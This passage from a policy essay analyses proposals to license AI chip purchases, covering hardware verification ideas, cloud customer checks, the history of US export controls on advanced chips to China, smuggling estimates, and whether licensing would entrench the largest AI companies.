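A simple counter also doesn't record what the operations are for. Answering customers' questions uses up a chip's budget just as training a new model does, so the regulator would still need reports or inspections to decide whether to renew.

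### What exists already

Parts of this technology are common. Keep the Future Human, an essay on preventing uncontrolled AI, points out that phones already keep fingerprint data in secure hardware and use cryptography to tie the hardware to approved software, which can make a stolen phone useless to the thief. Several research groups have proposed similar features for AI chips. These would be harder to protect, because a government that wanted to remove the limits from 50,000 chips could take some apart in a laboratory and spend years on the problem, while a thief might spend an afternoon on a stolen phone.

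*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* sorts hardware controls by how close they are to practical use. It places on-chip metering and hardware-enforced licensing, the controls a treaty would need most, among the least mature. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) lists some proposed components, including protected areas of a processor, small additional chips that monitor traffic to memory, and tamper-proof enclosures.

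New chip features also do nothing about the millions of chips that lack them. Equipment outside the chip may be more useful for those, because engineers can install it in existing data centres. Plan A would use it to separate training from ordinary use. During training, racks of chips must repeatedly exchange large model updates, but racks used only to answer questions mostly send and receive text. Inspectors could therefore remove the fast network between racks and limit the speed of the remaining one.

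With a limit of 10 megabytes a second, a rack would need more than a day to send one full update for a model with a trillion parameters, at one byte per parameter (10¹² ÷ 10⁷ = 100,000 seconds). It could still send text easily. A developer could partly get around the limit by compressing the updates or sending them less often, but researchers don't know how well that would work for the largest models.

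Inspectors might also want to wipe the memory in each rack regularly, so that secret training could not accumulate progress there. In an early test by Amodo Design, a hardware company, a verifiable wipe took about 24 hours, which is far too long for a data centre that has to serve customers all day.

Astral Codex Ten reports that the monitoring technology for Plan A could be ready in one to two years. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026) describes the tools as not yet ready to deploy. If a treaty paused training today, countries would probably have to shut data centres down and rely on inspectors and satellites to check compliance. Better tools would let the data centres reopen for permitted work, so countries would give up much less by joining a treaty.

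Checking where chips are is easier than checking what they do. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) compares in-person inspections, which could start immediately but require access to the buildings, with chips that prove their location remotely. In the usual remote method, a server at a known place sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply, and the server times the round trip. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives within a millisecond, the chip must be within about 100 kilometres of the server.

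Nvidia plans to require location checks from foreign "neoclouds", cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). The company has not said when the requirement will begin. CSET estimates that the checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best, which is enough to tell Malaysia from mainland China but not to identify a building. The checks also don't show who is renting a chip.

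### Checking cloud customers

Governments could learn who rents chips by making cloud providers check their customers' identities, as banks do. In January 2024 BIS proposed such a rule, which the Institute for Law & AI describes in detail. American providers would have to verify who their foreign customers were, keep records about them, and make sure foreign resellers did the same. They would also have to report any deal with a foreign customer that could lead to the training of an advanced model useful for cyber-attacks.

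The rule set no limit on how much a foreign customer could rent and created no licence. It was mainly meant to stop buyers from avoiding export controls by renting chips in the cloud that they couldn't import. It relied on a law for international emergencies, which covers only transactions involving a foreign country or person, so it could not have applied to an American start-up renting from an American provider. The government would need another law to cover such domestic rentals, perhaps the reporting power in the Defense Production Act.

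Chip sellers now face similar duties on some exports. Astral Codex Ten points out that the Trump administration's January 2026 policy allowing certain chip sales to China required chipmakers to check their customers' identities and to prove that those customers checked the identities of their own customers. The duties also cover the physical security of the chips. A domestic purchase licence could reuse much of this paperwork, which weakens the objection that such checks are impossible.

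The 2023 memo goes further than identity checks. It would require cloud providers to report large training runs by American customers as well as foreign ones. Providers generally can't see the work their customers run, so they would have to judge from signs such as how many chips a job used and for how long.

### Whether any design requires a government contract

None of these designs makes a government contract a condition of buying chips. The 2023 memo would, however, attach AI safety duties to federal contracts and grants. Any company or university that accepted this money would have to follow the rules on chips, training and release, and so would its customers. The author compared this with the Common Rule, under which institutions that take federal money must follow ethical standards in all their research on people, including research that the government doesn't fund.

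Customers are included because the government is a major client of a few cloud and hardware companies that most AI developers depend on. For example, a condition in the Pentagon's shared cloud contract could affect both OpenAI and Anthropic through their cloud providers, even if neither did any government work itself.

The Institute for Law & AI thinks the president could probably order agencies to put safety conditions in AI contracts without a new law. Courts require only a reasonably close connection between such an order and efficient government purchasing, and they have applied this test leniently. Very specific conditions have precedents, such as the rules in federal refrigerator contracts on reporting chemicals that damage the ozone layer. A similar clause could require contractors to report every purchase or sale of advanced chips. The president's power over grants is less clear,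 because Congress controls federal spending.

The government could also require contractors to stop dealing with companies that broke the rules. The Institute for Law & AI calls this a novel and aggressive use of funding conditions but expects it would survive in court. A privately funded company with no ties to federal contractors could still ignore the system.

Under the memo, a company that takes a government contract accepts extra duties, but it can avoid them by giving up federal money and still buy chips. Under the reported OpenAI idea, a company that gave up its contract would lose access to the chips.

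## How chip licensing has worked in US export controls

Export licensing provides the main practical evidence of what happens when a government lets only approved buyers have AI chips. Since October 2022, American companies have needed a licence to send their best chips to China. BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that issues the licences, has changed the rules about once a year. Chinese companies have far less compute than American ones. But restricted chips worth billions of dollars have probably reached China, and until November 2026 Chinese companies could legally rent these chips abroad.

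### How the rules identify a chip

The rules don't name products. They give each chip a score, total processing performance (TPP), which is its speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it is working on:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length

The A100 performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its score is 312 × 16 = 4,992. On 8-bit numbers it performs 624 trillion a second, which gives the same score (624 × 8 = 4,992). Halving the length of the numbers usually doubles the speed, so a manufacturer can't change the score much by quoting a different format.

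A chip needs a licence for China if it scores 4,800 or more. The A100 is only 4% above that threshold, which suggests that officials set it with the A100 in mind. In 2022 a chip needed a licence only if it could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more, and 600 is exactly the speed of the A100's link. Nvidia responded with the A800, essentially an A100 with a slower link, and sold it legally in China for about a year.

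BIS dropped the link-speed test in October 2023 and added a test of performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A data-centre chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 is now covered if its density is 5.92 or more. The A100 measures 826 square millimetres, so its density is about 6.04. Without this test, a manufacturer could sell several small chips to do the work of one large one. The 4,800 threshold seems to be unchanged, since Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) does not list a new one among the amendments.

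Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scored only 2,368, but it could read its memory at 4,000 gigabytes a second, twice as fast as the A100. The H20 was very good at running finished models, which often depends more on memory speed than on arithmetic. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia it needed a licence for the H20 too.

A domestic licence based on total processing performance (TPP) would have the same problem with chips designed to stay just below the threshold. It would also miss the AMD gaming cards in the tiny corp's $15,000 computer. Each card performs about 123 trillion operations a second and has a TPP of about 1,970. Six of them together are faster than two A100s, but TPP applies to each chip separately.

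### From near-prohibition to bargaining

The 2022 controls were meant to limit China's ability to buy or make advanced chips that BIS called "critical for military advantage". A company could apply for a licence, but in most cases officials began with a presumption of denial, meaning they would refuse unless the applicant gave a strong reason not to.

The 2023 changes extended the licence requirement to more countries, and to companies based in China or another country under a US arms embargo, wherever they operated. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore therefore needed a licence just as its parent did. Exporters later became unsure whether this still applied, according to *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau* (2026), so BIS issued guidance in May 2026 confirming that it did.

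In October 2024 BIS created something closer to a purchase licence. Its *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) let data-centre operators in some countries apply for approved status, so that suppliers could ship to them without a new licence for each order. BIS required an operator to have good physical and computer security, a record of obeying export law (or a credible plan to do so), and no ties to certain foreign militaries. An official can check most of these criteria, but they were not meant to establish whether the operator's customers would train a dangerous model.

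The Biden administration's last major chip rule, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* of January 2025, would have required licences for chip exports to almost every country. Close allies would have faced few restrictions, countries under arms embargoes would have had almost no access, and most others would have been capped, generally at about 50,000 H100s each over three years. The rule also created an export control on the parameters of some advanced models. Chip companies and allied governments objected, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS formally withdrew it in November 2026.

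President Trump then began to bargain over chip sales to China. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from certain sales there in return for licences. In December Trump said that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a version of the H100 with more and faster memory, if the government received 25%.

A January 2026 rule put the H200 decision into effect. Officials now review applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. BIS gave the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples.

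| Chip | Trillions of 16-bit operations a second | TPP | Starting point for a sale from the US to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | Case by case |
| H100 and H200 | 989 | 15,824 | Case by case |
| MI325X | 1,307 | 20,912 | Case by case |
| B200 (Blackwell) | 2,250 | 36,000 | Denial |

The MI325X is less than half a percent below the new limit, so officials had probably chosen the products first and the number afterwards.

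According to *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, chips made abroad must pass through the United States to qualify, and the importer pays a 25% duty there, or $7,500 on a $30,000 chip. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may explain why the government charges the duty on import.

The rule kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' subsidiaries outside China. A Chinese company may therefore have a better chance of getting H200s for a data centre in Shenzhen than for one in Singapore, where American officials could probably inspect the chips more easily.

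### American buyers first

The January rule also requires an exporter to certify that there is enough supply in the United States and that its sales to China will not delay American orders, according to *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*. The sales may not take up factory capacity needed for similar or better chips in a way that harms American security (Federal Register, 2026). The exporter must report how many of the same chips it has shipped to American users, because the chips it sells to China can't exceed half the total computing power of those shipments.

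The Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence (GAIN AI) Act, introduced by Senator Jim Banks in 2025, would have written a similar principle into law. Before selling advanced chips to China or another country of concern, a company would have had to certify that it had offered them to American buyers first, had no backlog of American orders, and was not giving the foreign buyer better terms. The Senate included the bill in its version of the annual defence act in October 2025. Nvidia opposed it, and Congress left it out of the final act that December.

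The bill has not become law, and it isn't among the three export bills that House leaders have added to this year's defence act. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report from 8 December that Congress was on track to pass the three bills within days. Banks now champions the AI Overwatch Act, which would stop sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). The bills had been in preparation for months. According to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026), they won wider support because of bipartisan criticism of Jensen Huang, who had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November.

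The GAIN AI Act would have given American customers priority for chips over buyers in China, regardless of how careful either was. It resembles a rated order under the Defense Production Act, but with every American customer in the priority group. Because it determines who gets chips first, it could be mistaken for a domestic purchase rule, but American companies, large or small, would not have needed permission to buy.

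### The November 2026 rule

Until last month, a Chinese developer that couldn't import a Blackwell chip could legally rent thousands of them in Malaysia. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* explains that BIS had decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export.

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) narrows that gap. It is an interim final rule, which means it took effect before the public could comment. It has two main licence requirements.

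The first depends on a data centre's customers. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre abroad if it knows that the data centre will provide a "significant" amount of compute to companies based in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. More than 20 countries are in the embargoed group, including China, Iran and North Korea. A company also counts as based in one of these places if its ultimate parent is. In export law, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is very likely, so a supplier can't avoid the requirement just by not asking.

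The second requirement depends on the destination country. Sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now needs a licence because BIS sees a high risk that they will be diverted elsewhere. Chips for companies with an American headquarters or parent are exempt from this requirement if the necessary monthly reports are filed.

The two requirements apply separately. In the examples below, 1,000 H100s are enough to count as significant.

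| Data centre | Country licence | Licence because of customers |
|---|---|---|
| American company in Malaysia, European customers | No, with monthly reports | No |
| American company in Malaysia, renting 1,000 H100s to a Chinese developer | No, with monthly reports | Yes |
| Malaysian company in Malaysia, local customers | Yes | No |
| Norwegian company in Norway, renting 1,000 H100s to a Chinese developer | No | Yes |
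| Any company in Texas, renting 1,000 H100s to a Chinese developer | No | No |

"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total, which is about 2,400 A100s, 760 H100s or 330 B200s. Whichever chips the data centre uses, the limit is 750,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second (12,000,000 ÷ 16). At 40% efficiency, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take that much hardware more than ten years. The limit is close to the 1,000-chip threshold in the 2023 licensing memo, but faster chips won't make it outdated, though better training methods still could.

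The limit applies to each data centre, or to a group of linked data centres that work as one. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies with several sites check whether theirs count as linked. A Chinese company could presumably stay below the limit at many unconnected sites. These would be well suited to running finished models for millions of users, though poorly suited to training one very large model.

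The rule also covers changes of use. If a data centre imports chips to serve local banks and later rents them to a Chinese developer, its owner or operator needs a licence at that point. A licence required only for the purchase would not cover such a change.

Commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what to show people on a shopping site or video app, are exempt. The exemption could be hard to police because a company could use the same chips to recommend videos during the day and train a language model at night.

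The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, and the public can comment until 19 January 2027. Data centres that already provided significant compute to the affected companies have 90 days, until 17 February, to get a licence or face restrictions on future supplies. Some chips already in transit when the rule took effect get a separate 30-day allowance. BIS also makes claims in the rule about the legal status of earlier rental arrangements, but Morrison Foerster thinks those claims could be challenged.

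BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and ordered BIS to issue it. Chris McGuire, a former State Department and White House official, called this unprecedented and took it as a sign that the Commerce Department had resisted the rule "to the bitter end", according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that other agencies had pushed for action for months and that Commerce had stood in the way. If this account is right, the gap stayed open partly because the licensing agency did not want to close it, and a domestic licensing agency could be just as reluctant.

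### Renting in the United States

Chinese companies can still rent chips inside the United States, because no chip leaves the country. About 13% of China's remote access to American AI chips comes from American data centres, according to a Center for Technology and Statecraft report described in *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips* (Rogelberg, 2026). ByteDance probably accounts for most of that. The report estimates that by the end of 2026 it will be renting the equivalent of 60,000 top Blackwell chips (range 10,000 to 200,000). Even 10,000 would be about 30 times the amount that needs a licence abroad.

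Some of these chips may be rented for TikTok's American business, of which ByteDance still owns 19.9%, and so may not help Chinese AI developers. But it is odd for the government to require a licence when a Chinese company rents 1,000 H100s in Norway and not when it rents them in Texas. Huang told senators in December that there was "largely no difference" between using chips remotely and possessing them.

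Chinese companies nevertheless rent mostly outside the United States. Rogelberg cites a likely explanation from the Carnegie Endowment, a research organisation: the US government can gather intelligence more easily inside its own borders. If so, some customers avoid American data centres even without a licence requirement because they expect to be watched there, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to supervise chips domestically.

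### How many chips get through

Nobody has a reliable count of smuggled chips. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips had reached China illegally during 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range was so wide that, two years after the controls began, outside experts could not say whether enforcement had kept smuggling minor or whether it had become a major source of China's computing power.

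Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* uses a different method, comparing Chinese and Malaysian records of the same trade. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. One explanation for the $3.2 billion gap is that sellers hid the servers' destination when exporting them from Malaysia. If each chip and its share of a server cost $40,000, the gap would represent about 80,000 chips.

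However, trade records often disagree for innocent reasons. Countries classify goods differently, and one may record where a product was made while the other records where it was last shipped from. Not every server contains restricted chips. The comparison also covers only one route and one kind of product, so it could miss a lot of smuggling through other routes or in other products.

In *Covert Compute*, Kondi (2026) searched Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company registers for particular buyers and sellers. These records pointed to purchases by universities, shipments through Southeast Asia, and an importer, already under examination by American officials, that brought in $4.6 billion worth of chips. This kind of evidence is better at showing that restricted chips reach Chinese users than at showing how many chips do.

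The largest suspected smuggling case involves Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that built data centres with Nvidia chips and rented them to Chinese technology companies. Rogelberg reports suspicions that it funnelled at least $7.5 billion worth of chips. Much of its business may have been renting, which was legal, so the value of any chips it smuggled could be far lower than the value of all the chips it bought.

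Enforcement has had little money and few staff for a trade of this size. BIS had a budget of about $191 million in 2025 to cover every kind of controlled product, and the Center for a New American Security found that a single export control officer covered Southeast Asia and Australia. Officers abroad also need the host government's cooperation, because they can't normally get a warrant to check, for example, that 2,000 servers are still in a warehouse.

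Konstantin Pilz, who co-wrote the Center for Technology and Statecraft report, expects the new country licences to make smuggling through Southeast Asia harder and push it towards Japan, Taiwan and Europe. According to Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026), BIS gave no country-by-country evidence for choosing the five, and the rule leaves open how officials will measure success. Without some estimate of how many chips were getting through before and after the rule, officials could not tell whether a fall in smuggling through Malaysia meant less smuggling overall or a shift to other routes.

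The Chip Security Act, one of the three bills in the defence act, is meant to make exported chips report their location. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* treats this as a serious option for finding diverted chips, though location reporting would not address chip rentals.

### Delays and lost sales

Licensing also delays and prevents legal sales. Reuters reported in August 2025 that turmoil at BIS had left thousands of applications waiting, in what one official called the worst backlog in more than 30 years. They included Nvidia's applications to sell the H20, which the government had already said it would approve. In the 2023 financial year, by contrast, BIS handled about 38,000 applications for all kinds of goods in an average of 38 days and refused only 2%.

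A sudden change in export rules can be expensive for a chipmaker. After the US began requiring a licence to export Nvidia's H20 to China in April 2025, the company recorded a $4.5 billion charge for inventory and purchase commitments it could no longer use. It also lost $2.5 billion in sales that quarter and expected to lose about $8 billion in the next. Nvidia had designed the H20 for China, so it had few other customers for the chip.

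The lost sales probably overstate the long-term cost to Nvidia, because it can sell its best chips elsewhere as fast as TSMC makes them. They also don't account for the boost to Chinese chipmakers that Ball described, which the US government may care about more. Huawei's small share of sales in 2025 suggests that this boost had not yet ended American companies' lead.

A domestic licence would move these costs onto American buyers. If a developer had spent $1 billion on a building and its chip licence arrived six months late, the building would stand mostly empty. Large companies could absorb the delay more easily than small ones.

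### How far Chinese developers trail

Epoch AI calculated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. These figures come from an index that combines many tests of ability, so they don't measure how many people each country's chips can serve.

A lag of seven months after four years of controls is about what the earlier calculation of delays would suggest for a modest gap in compute. If better methods make compute ten times as effective each year, a developer with about a quarter of the leader's compute should be seven months behind (10^(7/12) ≈ 3.8). If they make it three times as effective, a developer with about half the leader's compute should be seven months behind. Published research and distillation would shorten the delay for a given gap in compute.

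The share of the delay that comes from export controls is much harder to estimate, because American developers were ahead before 2022 and have had more money to spend. Still, Chinese companies would probably have bought many more chips without the controls. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the chip restrictions and not money, which is good evidence that the controls constrained at least one leading developer. Pilz told Rogelberg that American hardware is "still the best thing they can get their hands on."

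The value of a lead of a few months depends on how AI develops. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* puts recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI, at the centre of the debate over the controls. A seven-month lead could become very large if that process goes quickly, but may lose most of its value within a year if progress slows. Rhodium Group expects the US government to take a middle path between bargaining with China and enforcing the controls strictly.

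### What would change inside the United States

A domestic scheme would have many more potential buyers than BIS now deals with, but the number of applications would depend mostly on the threshold. According to Epoch AI's estimates, buyers worldwide spent about $48 billion on GB200s and GB300s in the last quarter of 2025. If they had spent it all on orders worth $130 million, the price of Heim's 5,000 H100s, they would have placed about 370 orders. With orders worth $208,000, the price of eight H100s, they would have placed about 230,000, six times the number of applications BIS handled in all of 2023. The real numbers would be far lower because a few companies buy most of the chips. Still, BIS's record suggests that an agency could handle the applications under a high threshold but might be overwhelmed under a low one.

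Under export controls, officials mostly check where a company and its owners are based. This is often on record, though companies can still hide behind subsidiaries and middlemen. For a safety licence, officials would instead have to judge whether an American company is careful enough, and four years of refusing Chinese buyers provide almost no evidence that they can. The approved-operator scheme is more relevant, since under it officials at least consider security and past conduct.

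Finding the chips would be much easier in the United States than abroad. American officials could inspect a data centre under its licence, get a warrant if the owner refused, and compare its chip purchases with its electricity use. They could also fine the company or prosecute its managers, who would usually have property and families in the country. Smuggling abroad works largely because a buyer can put itself and its chips beyond the reach of American law. A company running 30,000 chips in Texas can't easily do that, though someone hiding 100 chips could.

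Export controls can also succeed while letting some chips through, because their purpose is to keep China behind. If 140,000 smuggled chips reach buyers who wanted a million, the controls have still reduced what those buyers can do. A domestic licence meant to prevent a catastrophe has less room for error. If the smuggled chips were all H100s and one developer had them in one place, that developer could complete four training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP every 90 days. Smuggled chips are probably scattered among many owners, which makes this unlikely, but a licensing agency would need to look for large hidden clusters as well as track the total number of missing chips.

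## Whether it would entrench the largest AI companies

Critics of AI licensing often argue that it would protect the companies already in the lead. Applied to chips, the argument is that large companies hold government contracts and employ people to deal with regulators, while getting a licence costs a small buyer nearly as much as it costs a large one. Large companies also help write the rules and can shape them to suit themselves. On this view, restricting who may buy chips would make it harder for others to catch up.

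The best-known arguments that licensing would entrench the largest AI companies date from 2023 and concern licences for models rather than chips. Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, called licensing "a potent centralization force" because newcomers would need permission to build anything as good as the leading models. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, argued that under licensing only a handful of companies could develop the best AI.

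All three still hold broadly the same view. Willison (2026) quotes a June thread in which Howard wanted AI self-improvement opened up and democratised as much as possible. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan oppose licensing, though they now write more about preparing society for misuse than about competition. They accept that restricting access to advanced AI might help in the short run, and call export controls on chips a modest measure.

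### Who already has a contract

If buyers needed a government contract, companies that already have one, such as OpenAI and the big cloud providers, would qualify immediately. AI Now Institute (2025) complained that AI companies were getting guaranteed contracts and exemptions from regulation, which it compared to taxpayer-funded insurance.

A newcomer would start at a disadvantage. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, and two years later it owned Colossus, then the world's leading AI supercomputer. If buying the chips had required a government contract, xAI would have had to win one before it had much to offer, whereas it could have applied for a purchase licence once it had hired a security team.

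Requiring a government contract would favour companies with federal business, which are usually but not always large. It wouldn't protect every large developer, as Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows.

Raising the threshold doesn't remove this advantage. If the condition applied only above 5,000 H100s, a start-up without a contract would have to stop buying chips once it had that many, just as it was becoming a serious competitor, while a rival with a contract could continue.

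### What an application costs

Nobody has measured the cost of a domestic licence to buy chips, because none exists, but the effect of a fixed cost is easy to calculate. If an application costs F dollars and the buyer wants N chips at p dollars each, the application adds F ÷ (p × N) to the price. Suppose that lawyers, a security audit and staff time come to $200,000:

- 4 A100s ($48,000): 417%
- 96 H100s ($2.5 million): 8%
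- 6,000 H100s ($156 million): 0.13%
- 100,000 H100s ($2.6 billion): 0.008%

Only part of the cost of complying would be the same for buyers of every size, since guarding a large data centre costs more than locking a server room. An agency could also give small buyers a shorter form.

Research computing offers some evidence of who copes well with applications. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports that about 71% of the people using America's shared research computers from 2014 to 2023 worked at R1 universities, the most research-intensive group. Those universities do more computing research anyway, so paperwork can't explain the whole figure. But Allen and Taufer point out that better-funded universities have staff who help to prepare proposals, while researchers elsewhere do more of the preparation themselves on top of their teaching. Short deadlines make the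 problem worse. When the Energy Department opened a $293 million programme for AI in science in March 2026, the first deadline was about six weeks away.

Supporters of a licence can reply that it would change little because money has already concentrated compute. Chen (2026) reports in *Hyperscale capex dollar is buying less Nvidia* that the five largest cloud operators spent $181.5 billion on property and equipment in the June quarter. Epoch AI's figures show that the biggest owners' share of the world's AI compute was already growing in 2024 and 2025 without any domestic licence. A $200,000 application would add only about 0.1% to the cost of a $156 million chip purchase.

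This is a good reply for a purchase licence that covers only very large orders. It doesn't work for a contract condition, because investors can give a promising company more money but not a government contract.

### Who would write the rules

Regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it regulates, can happen without bribery. An agency that wrote security standards for AI data centres would need advice from people who run them, and many of those people work for a few companies. If the agency based its standards on what those companies already did, those companies could comply at almost no cost, while other operators might have to rebuild their data centres.

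Howard noted that an influential 2023 white paper on regulating frontier AI had many authors with connections to OpenAI and Google. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, backed licensing shortly after Altman did, according to Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer*. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, came closer to proposing a purchase rule. The AI Now Institute reported in 2023 that he wanted chips sold only to firms that could show they used the technology safely and ethically.

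Kapoor and Narayanan saw the lobbying for licences as regulatory capture already under way. They warned that if the lobbying succeeded, AI companies could dismiss their critics as uninformed outsiders. But the lobbying doesn't prove a selfish motive, since someone who sincerely feared advanced AI might ask for the same rules. The rules could also protect a company from competitors even if it had supported them for good reasons.

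Officials can easily fit a chip threshold to a particular product, as they probably did for AMD's MI325X in the January 2026 export rule. The example shows how much money can depend on one number, though it isn't evidence of regulatory capture.

Another reply is that some large companies would oppose a purchase rule. Chip companies have fought some export rules, but that is weak evidence of how they would respond to a domestic licence. Nvidia would probably dislike one because it would sell fewer chips to small buyers. It may need those buyers more as its largest customers spend a larger share of their money elsewhere. Chen calculates that Nvidia received 26.8 cents of every dollar that the five big cloud operators spent in the June quarter, down from 33.2 cents three quarters earlier. But a rule can hurt Nvidia and still help Google or Microsoft, so Nvidia's opposition wouldn't show whether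 the rule would entrench the largest AI companies.

Large companies may also seek exemptions. In *Open (For Business)*, Widder, Whittaker and West (2023) noted that many of the loudest calls to exempt open-source AI from European rules came from the big technology companies that open models were supposed to threaten. They argued that exemptions designed around those companies' views could concentrate power further. A chip rule could have the same problem if, for example, Congress exempted chips that a company designs for its own use. Google and Amazon could then keep expanding with their own chips, while a start-up buying from Nvidia would need permission.

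Requiring a contract would give companies fewer published criteria to lobby over than requiring a licence. They would instead compete for an agency's business, which large contractors already do well.

### How a head start could last

Howard's main concern was the difference between having a model and having access to a service based on it. A company with the full model can study it, alter it, and use it to improve the data and methods for the next one, while its customers get only a restricted service, such as a chatbot. The company can then build its next model sooner and widen its lead. A rule on chip purchases would make this worse, because an outsider that wants its own full model generally needs chips to train one.

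In the 2026 thread, Howard suggested that a lab with the best model should agree not to use it for research on more advanced AI, while everyone else could. He doesn't want to slow AI down himself, but offered this to labs that say they do. The rule wouldn't necessarily stop the best models from improving, as he thought it would by definition, because the second-best lab could use the leader's model to overtake it. But it would restrict the leader, whereas a contract condition would mostly restrict the companies trying to catch up.

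Kapoor and Narayanan listed other harms from having few developers. If thousands of apps depend on one model, they can share its security flaws. A job seeker could be rejected by every employer that uses the same model to screen applicants. A few companies could also influence what people consider acceptable to say. These are reasons to worry about concentration from any cause, but they don't show that a licence would increase it much.

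They also argued that licensing would be nearly impossible to enforce, because training costs keep falling and many people know how to build models. They thought it would gain a few years at most. This is in tension with their claim that licensing would entrench the largest companies, because a licence can't protect those companies for long if outsiders can easily build strong models anyway.

Both claims could still be partly true. American universities and start-ups would mostly obey the law, while criminals and foreign developers might not. The leading companies would then face fewer lawful competitors at home, and the public would be little safer.

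Open models may limit the damage to competition by giving customers alternatives to the licensed companies. Kapoor and Narayanan now say that the best open models are only months behind the leading closed ones. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect highly capable models to remain widely available. However, a strict American chip rule might leave only foreign developers and a few large American ones to train open models.

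### A laboratory, a start-up and an open model

The table shows which buyers would need permission under four possible limits. The first row is a typical academic project. Empire AI is a computing system shared by universities in New York, and Falcon was one of the most capable open language models of 2023. Falcon's developer trained it on 384 A100s, which have about the same processing power as 121 H100s. The table treats those chips as if the developer had bought them.

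| Buyer | Every A100 or better | Over 8 H100s | Over 1,000 H100s | Over 5,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research project with 4 A100s | Yes | No | No | No |
| Empire AI, 96 H100s | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Open developer with Falcon's 384 A100s | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Growing AI company, 6,000 H100s | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A rule covering every A100 would affect a great deal of ordinary research. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2026) examined 13,921 papers from three leading conferences on language technology. In these papers, A100-class chips have been the most common since 2023. Among the 2025 papers that gave enough detail, the median project had 1,248 trillion operations a second, the rating of four A100s. Only 11.7% of the papers that gave a number of chips used nine or more. These figures are approximate, because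 about half of the 2025 papers didn't give both the model and number of their chips. But a 2024 survey cited by Allen and Taufer also found that a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time, and that 85% of respondents had no budget for cloud computing.

Universities often buy chips for many projects at once, so a limit of eight H100s could affect them even though it seems high enough for most of these projects individually. Twenty researchers with four chips each need 80. Empire AI had 96 H100s in its first phase, according to CMSWire's *Universities Woefully Under-Resourced for AI Research Fight for Change*, enough for 24 four-chip projects at a time. A limit that ignored sharing would penalise universities for sharing chips, which is an efficient use of their money.

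Some evidence suggests that researchers need fewer chips than critics fear. In an older CSET survey of more than 400 AI researchers, more named talent than compute as a limit on which projects they pursued. Chen and colleagues found that from 2020 to 2023 the fifth of papers with the most computing capacity accounted for 84–90% of the reported total but only 27–32% of the citations. Both findings come from researchers who mostly had some chips, so they are weak evidence of what would happen to a laboratory that couldn't buy any.

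A rule on buying chips could still raise costs for start-ups that rent them. Suppose that smaller cloud companies couldn't get enough chips to expand, and that weaker competition raised the price of renting an H100 by 50 cents an hour. A start-up renting 500 of them for a month would pay an extra $180,000. Start-ups already depend heavily on the big providers. Google has said that 70% of generative AI start-ups use its cloud, though AI Now advises caution about that number.

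Training Falcon took 60 days and used about 553,000 chip-hours. At Amazon's hourly prices of $1.44 to $4.10, that would have cost between $0.8 million and $2.3 million. Kapoor and Narayanan estimated less than $1 million, since bulk prices are generally lower. A licence required only above 1,000 H100s would not have applied to such a project.

Developers of open models face another problem, which a higher threshold only postpones. A licence might require a developer to fix or withdraw a dangerous model after its release, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. A large company that sells access to its model could meet this condition much more easily than a non-profit that gives its model away.

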